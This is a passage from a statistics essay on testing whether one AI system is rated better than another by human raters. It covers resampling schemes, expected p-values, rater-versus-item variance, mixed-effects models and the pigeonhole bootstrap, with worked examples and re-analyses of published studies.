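| Keep all | Resample five | 0.022 | 0.003 | <0.00001 |
| Resample | Keep all five | 0.006 | 0.002 | <0.00001 |
| Resample | First only | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.005 |
| Resample | One at random | 0.053 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
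| Resample | Resample five | 0.021 | 0.007 | <0.00001 |

At perturbations of 0.3 and 0.7, every scheme had an error below 0.00001 with its best metric. Resampling items and keeping all their ratings did best overall, and Wein and colleagues recommend it. It also did well in a second test, which used 1,000 comments from the Stanford toxicity dataset and a simulation fitted to all 107,620 comments. Its smallest errors in that test ranged from less than 0.00001 to 0.006.

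These figures are flattering, because an analyst with real data doesn't know which metric will give the smallest error. Results for individual metrics at a perturbation of 0.05 are less encouraging:

| Data and metric | "True" p | Resample items, keep ratings | Resample both | Resample ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, mean absolute error | 0.068 | 0.197 | 0.341 | 0.332 |
| Simulated, wins | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
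| Simulated, mean squared error | 0.262 | 0.486 | 0.484 | 0.480 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 0.236 | 0.305 | 0.444 | 0.451 |
| Toxicity, wins | 0.27 | 0.480 | 0.440 | 0.464 |

Keeping the ratings helped considerably with mean absolute error, and with wins on the purely simulated data. It made almost no difference with mean squared error and did slightly worse than the alternatives with wins on the toxicity data.

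The metric mattered at least as much as the resampling scheme. One of the eight metrics averaged the responses to each item, then compared the distribution of those averages with the human distribution. B's shifts went up on some items and down on others, so they barely changed the distribution of averages. At a perturbation of 0.1, this metric's "true" p-value was 0.48, while mean absolute error gave 0.000002. The large p-value was not evidence that the systems performed equally well, because the metric could hardly detect B's errors.

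A single test set is also weak evidence about any of these methods, since p-values vary a lot between studies. Under a normal approximation, if the "true" value in this experiment is 0.05, a perfectly calibrated version of the method would give estimates between about 0.005 and 0.23 on 80% of test sets. An error of 0.1 on one test set may therefore be due to chance. Comparing the schemes with each other is more informative because they all used the same data, but their ranking could change on another test set.

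### Why resampling the ratings again adds too much noise

"Resample items, keep all ratings" probably performs well because item averages already contain rating noise. Some items happen to get raters who favour A and others get raters who favour B, which makes the item averages more spread out. Resampling the items reproduces that spread. Also resampling the ratings within each item adds the same kind of noise a second time.

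In the running example with fresh raters, N = 1,000 and K = 5, the variance of an item average is 0.25 + 1.00/5 = 0.45. Resampling each item's five ratings with replacement adds another 0.16. This is less than 1.00/5 = 0.20 because five ratings are, on average, less spread out around their own mean than around the true mean.

| Scheme | Variance per item | Standard error | Compared with the correct value |
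|---|---|---|---|
| Resample items, keep all ratings | 0.45 | 0.0212 | Correct |
| Resample items and ratings | 0.61 | 0.0247 | 16% too large |
| Resample items, one rating at random | 1.25 | 0.0354 | 67% too large |
| Keep all items, resample ratings | 0.16 | 0.0126 | 40% too small |

The 16% excess shrinks to 8% with 20 ratings per item and 2% with 100. It would be larger if the items differed less, reaching 34% at five ratings per item if they didn't differ at all. Keeping the items fixed makes the standard error too small, because it omits the variation between items.

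Using one random rating per item gives the correct standard error for a study that collected only one rating per item, but not for a study that averages five. Some of this scheme's errors were small partly because Wein and colleagues compared it with a "true" p-value for single ratings.

For metrics such as mean absolute error, resampling the ratings also hides part of the difference between the systems, as collecting fewer ratings per item does. The average of five resampled ratings has 1.8 times the original average's variance around the true item average, so it is about as noisy as an average of 2.8 ratings. This may be why the estimate for mean absolute error rose from 0.197 to 0.341 when Wein and colleagues resampled both items and ratings.

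Resampling both the items and the ratings of an existing dataset counts the rating noise twice. This problem doesn't arise when a simulator draws new items and new ratings from known distributions, because the noise then enters only once.

### The reported value is an average of p-values

An ordinary p-value comes from comparing one observed difference with the null scores. Step 7 instead computes a p-value for every alternative score and averages these p-values. When the alternative scores come from new simulated studies, the result is an *expected p-value*, which is the average p-value over many repeats of a study, given a particular true difference. Homan and colleagues use this term for their own version.

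Expected p-values have a long history in statistics. Vexler (2020), in *Valid p-Values and Expectations of p-Values Revisited*, traces the idea to Dempster and Schatzoff in 1965. Sackrowitz and Samuel-Cahn (1997), in *P-Values as Random Variables; Expected P-Values*, proposed it as a replacement for power, because power depends on a chosen significance level and the expected p-value does not. Vexler gives the definition

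expected p-value = Pr(T₀ ≥ T_A)

where T₀ is the test result from a study with no true difference and T_A is the result from an independent study with the difference of interest. With no difference, each is equally likely to be larger, so the expected p-value is 0.5. This is why the "true" p-values in Wein and colleagues' experiment were close to 0.5 when A and B were identical.

Vexler also shows that one minus the expected p-value equals the power averaged over all significance levels from 0 to 1. That average includes levels nobody would use, such as 0.6, so two tests with the same expected p-value can have different power at 0.05.

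When there is a real difference, the average p-value across studies is larger than the p-value of a typical study. Suppose the true difference is 2.33 standard errors. If a study's observed difference equals the true one, its one-sided p-value is 0.01. If the observed difference is one standard error smaller, the p-value is 0.09, and if it is one standard error larger, the p-value is 0.0004. Underestimates therefore raise the average p-value much more than overestimates lower it.

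If the results are normally distributed and both collections have the same spread, the expected p-value is Φ(−θ/√2), where θ is the true difference measured in standard errors and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 appears because both T₀ and T_A vary.

| Expected p-value | One-sided p-value at the true difference | Power of a one-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 32% |
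| 0.10 | 0.035 | 57% |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 75% |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 95% |

An expected p-value of 0.05 corresponds to about 75% power in a one-sided test and 64% in a two-sided test. Reaching 90% power in a one-sided test requires an expected p-value of about 0.02, which takes roughly 58% more items than an expected p-value of 0.05.

The difference also matters when an analyst applies step 7 to real data, where the alternative scores are centred on the observed difference rather than the true one. In the running example with 200 items, an observed difference of 0.1 has an ordinary two-sided p-value of 0.035 and a one-sided p-value of 0.018, but an averaged p-value of 0.068. At the 0.05 level, the result is significant by either ordinary test but not by the averaged p-value.

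If the null scores have the correct spread, requiring an averaged p-value below 0.05 is equivalent to requiring an ordinary one-sided p-value below 0.01. If the true difference is 2.33 standard errors, the averaged test detects it in only half of studies, compared with 75% for an ordinary one-sided test at the 0.05 level. An analyst who wants an ordinary p-value should compare the observed difference with the null scores once, without averaging.

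Homan and colleagues also use the data to choose the direction of the test. They compare the medians of the alternative and null scores, then count extreme results on whichever side the alternative median falls. This doubles the false-positive rate of a one-sided test. The rate would rise from about 1% to 2% with averaging, and from 5% to 10% with an ordinary one-sided p-value.

### No study reports false-positive rates

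A p-value is useful only if small values are rare when the null hypothesis is true. Vexler calls a p-value *valid* if, under the null hypothesis, its probability of being at or below any level α is at most α. Testing at the 5% level with a valid p-value therefore gives false positives in at most 5% of studies.

By Vexler's definition, a significance test should control the false-positive rate. Søgaard and colleagues recommended a threshold of p < 0.0025 to keep that rate below 5%. Wein and colleagues, discussing this work, disagree with the aim and call the false-positive rate an "intuitive but completely non-standard" target. But a small difference between the estimated and "true" p-values doesn't establish that the test controls false positives, particularly when the "true" value is itself an average.

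In their results, resampling items and using only the first rating gave p-values below 0.05 for two identical systems on four of six metrics: 0.024 for mean absolute error, 0.013 for mean squared error, 0.015 for cosine similarity and 0.008 for rank correlation. All four p-values came from the same responses, so they are closer to one false alarm than to four. Estimating the false-alarm rate would require many test sets.

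None of the later studies that use the method reports a rate either. Homan and colleagues present results for perturbations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, so system B is always worse in their results. *Forest vs Tree*, by Pandita and colleagues, mixes the two systems' responses by coin flip and uses perturbations from 0.1 to 0.4. Their later paper on modelling annotators uses the same range.

The omission matters most for Homan and colleagues' claim that their method has more power than standard tests, because a test whose p-values are too small will also look powerful whenever a real difference exists. On simulated toxicity data with a perturbation of 0.1, their method reached 90% power with less data than a paired permutation test, Welch's *t*-test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. They also treat smaller p-values as more accurate, because system B really is worse and the correct p-value should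 approach zero as the data grow, but this criterion would also favor a test whose p-values are too small.

In the running example, with 200 items and five fresh raters per item, a correct two-sided test has 56% power to detect the difference of 0.1. If the two systems' ratings on an item are independent, as in the coding and writing example, comparing the observed difference with the pooled null scores appears to raise power to about 76%. The entire gain comes from the null scores being too tightly clustered, and the same test would give false positives in about 17% of studies of equally good systems. Averaging the p-values instead of pooling the null scores brings that rate down to about 2% in each direction.

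Researchers could settle the question with the existing simulator by generating 1,000 test sets with no perturbation, running the full procedure on each, and counting how many p-values fall below 0.05. The estimated rate would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. This would test the method on interchangeable systems. They should also do a second run that perturbs A and B independently by the same amount, to test the method on systems that differ but are equally accurate on average. Wein and colleagues' simulator already has a separate setting for A's perturbation, but they kept it at zero in every experiment.

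## Check whether the difference would hold with other raters

When the same five people judge every item, the item differences aren't independent, because a rater who leans towards A does so on every item. How much this matters depends on which of two claims the evaluator wants to make.

- *These raters prefer A.* The claim covers only the people who took part. Statisticians call such raters *fixed*.
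- *Raters of this kind prefer A.* The people who took part stand for a larger pool, and another study would use different members of it. Such raters are *random*, meaning that the analysis treats them as a sample.

When several radiologists read the same scans with two imaging techniques, researchers must also choose whether to claim a difference for those radiologists only or for others too. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, give a separate test for each claim and complain that authors too often don't say which one they are making.

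### The variance of the mean difference

In a crossed design, N items and R raters produce NR rating differences. Averaging the running example's formula over all of them gives

D = 0.1 + (average of N item terms) + (average of R rater terms) + (average of NR residuals)

The average of *n* independent terms has 1/*n* of the variance of one term, so

Var(D) = item variance/N + rater variance/R + residual variance/(NR)

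The rater variance is divided only by R, the number of raters, because a rater's lean toward one system is the same on every item. Averaging one rater's judgments over 200 items doesn't reduce that lean.

With 200 items and five raters, the running example gives:

| Component | Variance | Divided by | Contribution to Var(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between items | 0.25 | 200 | 0.00125 |
| Between raters | 0.04 | 5 | 0.00800 |
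| Residual | 0.96 | 1,000 | 0.00096 |

The rater component is 3% of the variance of a single rating difference but 78% of the variance of the mean difference. Treating the raters as a sample gives a standard error of √0.01021, or 0.101. Treating them as fixed removes the rater term and gives a standard error of √0.00221, or 0.047.

An observed difference of 0.1 is therefore 2.1 standard errors from zero for the narrow claim (p = 0.033) but only 1.0 for the wide one (p = 0.32, or slightly more after allowing for the small number of raters). The five raters seem to prefer A, but five people from a pool with no overall preference could easily show the same average difference.

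The number of different people matters even when the number of ratings stays the same. These are the standard errors for the wide claim in the three designs described earlier, all with 1,000 ratings:

| Design | People | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nested, new raters for each item | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| Batched, new raters for each block of 20 items | 50 | 0.055 |
| Crossed, the same raters throughout | 5 | 0.101 |

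An analyst who treats the crossed data as if they came from 1,000 people will find significant differences too often. If the pool has no preference, a test that uses a standard error of 0.047 instead of 0.101 is significant at the 5% level in about 36% of studies.

Simulations based on real ratings give a similar figure. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had 60 crowd workers rate summaries from four systems, along with human reference summaries, for coherence and repetition. They fitted a statistical model to the ratings, removed the differences between systems, and simulated studies with 100 documents and three ratings per summary. With only three raters in total, both the *t*-test and a randomisation test found a significant difference in about 40% of studies. With 60 raters, the false-positive rate was still about three percentage points too high. The rate was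 correct only when each rater judged a single document and the analyst averaged the ratings for each document.

Readers often can't tell whether a published comparison has this problem. Steen and Markert surveyed 95 human evaluations of summarisation systems and found that only 26 fully described who rated what. In almost all of those 26, a few people judged everything.

### Severity cancels, but leaning does not

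Suppose rater *j* has a general severity and also a lean towards one system. Leaving out the items and the noise,

A's score = A's quality + severityⱼ + ½ leanⱼ

B's score = B's quality + severityⱼ − ½ leanⱼ

Subtracting the second score from the first removes the rater's overall severity but keeps their preference for one system. This is less reliable near the ends of the scale, because a lenient rater who gives almost everything a 5 has little room to show a preference.

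When every reader uses both techniques, Hillis and Schartz's planning formulas therefore require the system-by-rater variance but not the variance of severity. The system-by-rater variance is half the variance of the raters' true differences. Published analyses of single scores usually report this halved figure, which would be 0.02 in the running example. An analyst would have to double it before using the formula above.

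How severely each rater scores matters again when different people score the two systems. Using data from a study of heart scans, Hillis and Schartz calculate that a design in which eight radiologists each read 134 cases with both techniques has about 80% power to detect their target difference. If each radiologist used only one technique, the design would need 20 radiologists and about a quarter more readings to reach the same power.

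Rater severity also matters when the aim is to measure the items. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 200 movie-recommendation dialogues on 18 qualities, and kept those from 117 crowd workers. Each worker saw about ten dialogues. When the analysis ignored who gave each rating, the estimated reliability of a single rating was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. When it allowed for differences in severity between workers, the estimates rose to between 0.12 and 0.30.

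Differences between individual raters also affect comparisons between groups of people. *Who and What?* repeated an earlier analysis of how raters' personal characteristics relate to their ratings. Every significant effect disappeared once the model allowed for differences in severity between individuals. That result doesn't apply when the same people rate both systems, because each person's severity cancels out.

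### A *t*-test on the raters' averages

The simplest test of the wide claim reduces each rater to one number:

1. For each rater, average A's score minus B's over all items.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of these R averages.
3. Divide the mean by (standard deviation/√R), and compare the result with a *t*-distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom.

The test needs no estimate of the variance components, because the spread of the raters' averages already includes differences in how far each rater leans towards A or B. It has little power with few raters, because each contributes only one average. With three raters, the observed difference must be 4.30 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 1.96 in a large sample. If all three raters favour A, by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points, the p-value is still 0.07.

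In the running example with 200 items, a rater's average has a standard deviation of √(0.04 + 0.96/200), or 0.21. With that spread, the smallest significant difference is:

| Raters | Standard errors needed | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.10 |

With a true difference of 0.1, the test has about 8% power with three raters and 13% with five. It assumes that the leans follow a bell curve, which can't be checked with only three raters. A permutation test that flips the signs of whole raters' averages avoids this assumption, but its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25 with three raters and 0.0625 with five, so it needs at least six to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

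A few raters can be enough when the difference is large. In the audiology evaluation described earlier, a *t*-test on the four raters' average differences gives p = 0.03, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.3 to 2.5 points. The calculation is rough because the raters did not all score the same cases.

Hillis and Schartz note that this *t*-test treats the items as fixed. It leaves out the item variance/N, so its standard error in the running example is 0.095, not 0.101. The omission hardly matters with five raters and 200 items, but with 50 raters and 50 items the test would give 0.034 when the correct figure is 0.079. An analyst who wants to generalise to new raters and new items can estimate the full variance as

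(variance of the raters' averages)/R + (variance of the items' averages)/N − (residual variance)/(NR)

The first two terms each include the residual noise, so the formula subtracts it once. In the running example, this gives 0.00896 + 0.00221 − 0.00096 = 0.01021, as before. Hillis and Schartz's test combines the variances equivalently and adjusts the degrees of freedom. Here the adjusted value is about 5.2, which gives a p-value of 0.37 for a difference of 0.1.

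In a batched design, Steen and Markert suggest averaging all the ratings in each block. Different blocks share neither raters nor items, so the block averages are independent and an ordinary test is valid. This works only if the evaluator assigns the blocks in advance, so it doesn't work when crowd workers can judge as many items as they like.

### Eight systems, three raters and no clear winner

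*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, September 2026) shows how the choice of claim can affect a leaderboard. Sadab and Sakhawat re-examined their own benchmark, in which eight language models summarised the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers each rated all eight outputs for 290 sentences on a 5-point scale, so the design was fully crossed, with 6,960 ratings and none missing.

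Their analysis of variance gives a *mean square* for each source of variation, which measures how much averages differ after scaling for the number of ratings behind them:

| Source | Mean square |
|---|---|
| Raters (severity) | 1,345.16 |
| Systems | 11.85 |
| System by rater (leaning) | 20.25 |
| Residual | 0.64 |

An F-test divides the systems' mean square by one that represents noise, and chance alone would produce a ratio near 1. Dividing by the residual mean square gives F(7, 4046) = 18.62, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. Dividing by the system-by-rater mean square gives F(7, 14) = 0.59, with a p-value of 0.76. The second test is the right one if the three raters represent a larger pool. The numbers in brackets are degrees of freedom, and the second falls from 4,046 to 14 because only three people provide evidence about how raters lean toward particular systems.

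The results of the 28 pairwise comparisons changed just as much. Paired tests over sentences, which treat the raters as fixed, found 19 significant differences, or 13 after a correction for multiple comparisons. Tests that treated each rater as one observation found none. All three raters agreed on the better system in only 5 of the 28 pairs, fewer than the 7 expected if each had ranked the systems at random.

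The winner also depended on the panel:

| Panel | Top system | Rank of Claude-3-Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters | Gemma-3-27B | 3 |
| Without rater 1 | Claude-3-Haiku | 1 |
| Without rater 2 | Gemma-3-27B | 4 |
| Without rater 3 | Mistral-Large | 8 |

According to the abstract, removing any one rater changes the winner, but Gemma-3-27B stays first without rater 2. Removing either of the other two raters does change the winner, so the leaderboard is still useless as a guide to what other raters would prefer.

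Sadab and Sakhawat stress that rater identity explains far more of the variation in ratings (22.1%) than system identity does (0.7%). Most of the rater variation is severity, with the three raters averaging 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Severity cancels when the systems are compared, because everyone rated every system. The comparison is damaged by raters' leanings toward particular systems. Based on the paper's mean squares, these account for only about 2.3% of the total variation, but that is still more than three times the systems' share.

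Output length was one source of the leaning. For each extra emoji, one rater's score rose by 0.329 points on average, another's rose by 0.085, and the third's fell by a negligible 0.024. Gemma-3-27B averaged 4.95 emojis, while the lowest-ranked system, Grok-4-Fast, averaged 2.58. The first rater's preference for longer outputs would by itself put Gemma about 0.8 points ahead of Grok, more than twice the actual gap of 0.34. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only outputs of equal length, Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from sixth place to first.

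A comparison of systems can be stable even when raters agree little on individual outputs. When Steen and Markert collected coherence ratings, agreement was only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They repeatedly split the study into halves that shared neither raters nor documents, and the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96. They had 60 raters, and the gaps between their systems were much larger, up to 1.7 points on a 7-point scale.

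### Would 27 raters be enough?

Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that 27 raters would make the emoji ranking reliable. They define reliability, G, as the share of the variance in the systems' average scores that comes from true differences between systems:

G = system variance / (system variance + leaning variance/raters + smaller terms that shrink with more sentences)

They report a G of 0.336 for the actual study, and say that the usual target of 0.8 needs 27 raters.

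The 0.336 and the 27 appear to use the wrong value for the variance between systems. The eight published averages range from 3.325 to 3.667 and have a variance of about 0.012, and putting that variance into the formula reproduces both figures. But the averages differ partly because these three raters leaned towards some systems, so the variance of the averages overstates the true differences between systems.

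The standard estimate removes this noise by subtracting the system-by-rater mean square from the systems' mean square, then dividing by the 870 ratings of each system:

(11.85 − 20.25)/870 = −0.0097

A variance can't be negative, so the usual practice is to set a negative estimate to zero. Here it means that the eight averages were closer together than expected from the raters' leaning alone. If the true variance were zero, the systems would all be equally good, and no number of raters could rank them reliably.

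Three raters can't establish that either. A rough 95% confidence interval for the true system variance, based on the F-ratio of 0.59, runs from zero to about 0.04. At the upper end, eight raters would reach the target. The required panel size could therefore be anywhere from eight to infinity, so the data don't support 27 or any other particular number. Sadab and Sakhawat are right, though, that adding sentences can't make up for having only three raters, because only adding raters reduces the leaning term.

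For the same reason, the p-value of 0.76 is weak evidence that the systems are equally good. The mean squares give a standard error of √(2 × 20.25/870), or 0.22 points, for the difference between two systems. The 95% confidence interval for Gemma-3-27B minus Grok-4-Fast runs from about −0.12 to 0.80 on a 5-point scale, so the data are compatible with no difference but also with a gap of most of a point.

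### Mixed-effects models

A *mixed-effects model* is a regression that estimates the average difference between systems, along with the variances between raters and between items. It can handle missing ratings and uneven workloads, which the simple formulas can't. Steen and Markert recommend such models, as does *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. However, the result depends on which rater effects the model includes.

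A *random intercept* lets each rater have a different average score, which captures severity. A *random slope* lets the difference between systems vary from rater to rater, which captures leaning. In the notation of the R package lme4, a model of individual scores with both effects for raters and items is

score ~ system + (1 + system | rater) + (1 + system | item)

A model of the raw ratings that uses (1 | rater) instead of (1 + system | rater) has no term for how far each rater leans toward one system. If the analyst models the differences between the two systems' ratings, as in the running example, intercepts are enough. Subtracting one rating from the other removes the rater's severity, and each rater's average difference is their lean.

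In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2025), nine trained raters scored code from three language models on 207 tasks, with three raters scoring each of the ten criteria. The variance between raters was only 0.0014, compared with a residual variance of 2.8027, and Song and colleagues concluded that the raters were highly consistent.

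The programming study's model had rater intercepts but no slopes, so the variance of 0.0014 measures only how much raters differed in severity. Suppose one rater always gives A a 4 and B a 3, and another always gives A a 3 and B a 4. Both average 3.5, so the variance of their intercepts is zero, yet they disagree about which system is better. The raters in the study may well have agreed, since they were trained together and quality controllers reviewed the scores and resolved inconsistencies, but we can't tell that from the reported variance.

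The model also had no term for tasks. In that model, GPT-4.0 was significantly better than GPT-3.5, by 0.061 points per criterion with a standard error of 0.030. When Song and colleagues instead bootstrapped the total scores for each task, the average difference was the same, but it was not significant, and the confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.11 per criterion.

In real data, raters can lean substantially towards one system or the other even when the estimated variation in their intercepts is zero. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* reports models with intercepts and slopes fitted to several large sets of ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In two of these sets, one on language modelling and one on summarisation, the estimated standard deviation was 0 for the raters' intercepts but 0.11 to 0.13 for their slopes, which is about half a point on a 5-point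 scale.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, reports the same limitation for groups of questions. He compared six language models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. A model with only an intercept for each subject gave nearly the same standard error for a difference between two language models as an analysis that ignored the pairing of questions (0.0157). Every language model answered questions in every subject, so a subject's overall difficulty largely cancelled out of the difference. Rater intercepts cancel for the same reason. They may reduce the residual, but they can't add the uncertainty that comes from raters leaning toward one system.

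With few raters, even the right model can give a standard error that treats the raters as fixed. This happens when the raters' averages are close together by chance and the software estimates the variance of leaning as exactly zero. In the running example, it would happen in about 10% of studies with three raters and 2% of studies with five. An estimate of zero from a small panel is therefore weak evidence about how much a larger pool would disagree, and a *t*-test on the raters' averages is a useful check.

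The same dependence arises when human labels are the reference. Pandita and colleagues found that accounting for raters' behaviour across items raised p-values and the number of ratings needed.

### When to treat the raters as fixed

Sometimes the result only needs to hold for the raters who took part. A hospital may have a panel of three specialists who approve every patient leaflet, and may want to know which of two systems writes drafts that this panel rates more highly. Including rater variance would address whether the difference holds for other raters, which the hospital doesn't need to know. The result applies only while the panel's membership stays the same.

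A small panel is a weaker reason to treat raters as fixed. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any claim about readers in general. With fewer than four, they advise treating the readers as fixed and describe such a study as an important first step. This is sensible advice about which claim to make, but having only three raters doesn't make their preferences more representative.

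Testing the narrow claim also takes fewer cases. In the heart-scan example, a study with five radiologists needs 126 cases for 80% power if the analysis treats the radiologists as fixed, and 213 if it treats them as a sample. This gives evaluators an incentive to run the fixed analysis and then word the conclusion as if it applied to all raters.

The same issue arises when the raters are language models. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, three models scored language learners' responses. Treating the three models as fixed raised the reliability of their combined score from .93 to .98, but the higher figure does not apply to scores from other capable models.

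Evaluators who are unsure can run both analyses to see which findings depend on the particular raters. Svalkvist, Fagman and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations*, asked five observers to rate scans of 25 patients, reconstructed with a deep-learning method or an older one. They treated the observers as fixed because there were only five, then repeated the analysis treating them as a sample, which widened the confidence intervals. At an ultra-low radiation dose, the deep-learning method kept its advantage on nine of the ten image-quality questions. At the full dose, one version of it no longer had a significant advantage on two questions.

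For the running example, a report could state that raters preferred A by 0.10 points, with a standard error of 0.047 for these five raters and 0.101 for raters of this kind in general. It could also list each rater's average difference, which takes only one line for five raters and lets readers see whether the preference was shared or came from one person.

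## Resample raters as well as items

The *t*-test on raters' averages needs a separate difference between the systems for each rater. A metric such as accuracy against a majority vote doesn't provide one, because it combines the raters' labels before comparing the systems. Resampling works for any metric, but a claim about raters in general requires resampling both raters and items, in a way that matches who rated what. Pandita and colleagues describe three schemes for doing this in their May 2026 paper on modelling annotators.

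### Three resampling schemes

The earlier four-item example gives these rating differences, A's score minus B's:

| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +0.33 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | −2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +0.33 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1.67 |
| Average | +0.50 | +0.25 | −1.50 | −0.25 |

- The *crossed scheme* draws items and raters independently. Draw four items with replacement, say 1, 2, 2 and 4, then three raters, say 1, 3 and 3, and use those three for every item. The new average is −1.00, because Rater 3 counts twice on every item.
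- The *nested scheme* draws items in the same way, then draws raters separately for each one. For the same four items, the raters might be 1, 2, 2, then 1, 3, 3, then 2, 2, 3, then 1, 1, 3. The new average is −0.33. Rater 3 counts twice on one item and not at all on another, so this person's lean towards B varies less from one resample to the next.
- The *batched scheme* applies when, for example, one group judged items 1 and 2 and another group judged items 3 and 4. Draw batches, then draw items and raters within each batch, using the same drawn raters for all of that batch's items.

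Over all possible draws from this table, the average has a standard deviation of 0.67 under the crossed scheme and 0.51 under the nested one.

| Scheme | Design it matches | What the records must show |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed | Every rater judges every item | Who gave each rating |
| Nested | Each item has its own raters | Which item each rating belongs to |
| Batched | One group per block of items | The batch, and who gave each rating within it |

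The crossed and batched schemes require each rater to have a unique identifier that stays the same across items. Without these identifiers, an analyst can still run the nested scheme, but it will understate the uncertainty if the same people judged many items.

### What changed when the simulations tracked raters

Pandita and colleagues used DICES, which is crossed, and the Stanford toxicity dataset, whose 17,280 raters worked in batches. They also used D3code, a set of 4,554 items that 4,309 people from 21 countries labelled for offensiveness.

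In each of 1,000 repetitions, the researchers drew three sets of human ratings on the same items to serve as the reference labels, system A's responses and system B's responses. They then perturbed B by changing a fraction of its responses at random. They tried eight metrics, budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, and between 1 and 100 ratings per item. The table shows some results at a perturbation of 0.3. Each cell gives the smallest budget that reached p < 0.05, with the lowest p-value at that budget.

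| Data and metric | Nested scheme (raters not tracked) | Crossed or batched scheme (raters tracked) |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 (0.019) | 5,000 (0.045) |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 (0.020) | 1,000 (0.032) |
| DICES, precision | 50,000 (0.036) | Not reached |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 (0.035) | 2,500 (0.009) |
| Toxicity, wins | 500 (0.024) | 2,500 (0.006) |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 (0.011) | 1,000 (0.034) |

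These p-values are averages of the kind described earlier. Under the same normal approximation, 0.019 corresponds to about 90% power in a one-sided 5% test and 0.045 to about 77%. The gap was wider at a perturbation of 0.2, where accuracy on DICES needed 25,000 ratings to reach significance under the nested scheme and never reached it under the crossed one. That fits the variance formula, since adding items does not reduce the variance from raters' leanings and the simulation never drew more than 100 raters.

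The DICES comparison is cleaner because both schemes draw items in the same way. The fivefold increase for accuracy on the toxicity data is a much rougher estimate. The researchers tested only budgets of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 10.

Repeated comments also explain part of that increase. The batched scheme draws 20 comments with replacement from a batch of 20, so it includes only about 13 different comments on average. The nested scheme draws from all 107,620 and rarely repeats one. Repeats on this scale can nearly double the variance, and therefore the budget, even if raters have no leanings. For mean absolute error, the budget at most doubled.

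The simulated systems are also unusual because each is made up of resampled people. System A gives 40 responses to each DICES conversation, and the same 40 draws of raters supply them every time, so those raters' leanings persist across conversations. When a language model is sampled 40 times per item, its responses to one item aren't linked in this way to its responses to the next. Some of the extra variance therefore comes from the simulated systems rather than the reference labels, and tracking raters might matter less with real systems.

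### The pigeonhole bootstrap

Statisticians call the crossed scheme the *pigeonhole bootstrap*. In *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007), Owen named it after a 1956 model by Cornfield and Tukey and studied it on tables in which most cells were empty. The analyst draws raters and items separately and keeps every rating that a drawn rater gave to a drawn item. If a rater never judged an item, that pair stays empty, so the number of ratings varies between resamples. As *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains, if a resample includes a participant twice and an item three times, each of that participant's responses to that item appears six times.

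Pandita and colleagues note that their schemes may need adapting when raters judge sparse or overlapping sets of items. The pigeonhole bootstrap already handles such data. It would suit D3code, where raters judged different numbers of items. Pandita and colleagues report only the nested scheme for that dataset.

Owen writes the variance of an average of *n* ratings as

Var = (*ν*₁ × item variance + *ν*₂ × rater variance + residual variance)/*n*

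where *ν*₁ is the number of ratings that share a rating's item, counting the rating itself and averaged over all ratings, and *ν*₂ is the same for its rater. With 200 items and five raters who judge everything, *ν*₁ is 5 and *ν*₂ is 200. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws single ratings, in effect replaces both with 1. In Owen's example of 100 million Netflix ratings, the average rating shared its film with about 56,200 ratings and its customer with about 646. The ordinary bootstrap therefore makes the films' contribution to the variance about 56,200 times too small.

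In large sparse tables, the pigeonhole bootstrap replaces *ν*₁ and *ν*₂ with *ν*₁ + 2 and *ν*₂ + 2, and triples the residual variance. It slightly overstates the variance when *ν*₁ and *ν*₂ are large, but it can still detect small effects. For example, Netflix customers gave films an average of 3.616 stars on Sundays and 3.596 on Tuesdays, and the average difference across ten pigeonhole resamples was about eight times its standard deviation.

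### Why no scheme is exact

A better way of drawing rows and columns would not remove the error. McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, proved that for crossed data, no resampling scheme whose draws don't depend on the ratings gives a reliable variance estimate in every case, even with unlimited items and raters.

The unbiased variance estimate given earlier subtracts the residual variance, so it can be negative for some datasets. The variance of resampled averages is never negative, and McCullagh showed that no estimate with that property can match the unbiased one in every case.

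For a complete table, McCullagh gives the size of each error. The crossed scheme multiplies the item variance by (N − 1)/N, the rater variance by (R − 1)/R, and the residual variance by almost 3. If items and raters have no variance of their own, the result is up to three times too large. These are the standard errors that each method would give on average in the running example, with five raters who all judge 200 items:

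| What the analyst resamples | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Single ratings | 0.035 |
| Items, keeping all their ratings | 0.047 |
| Items, then raters within each item | 0.055 |
| Items and raters independently | 0.101 |
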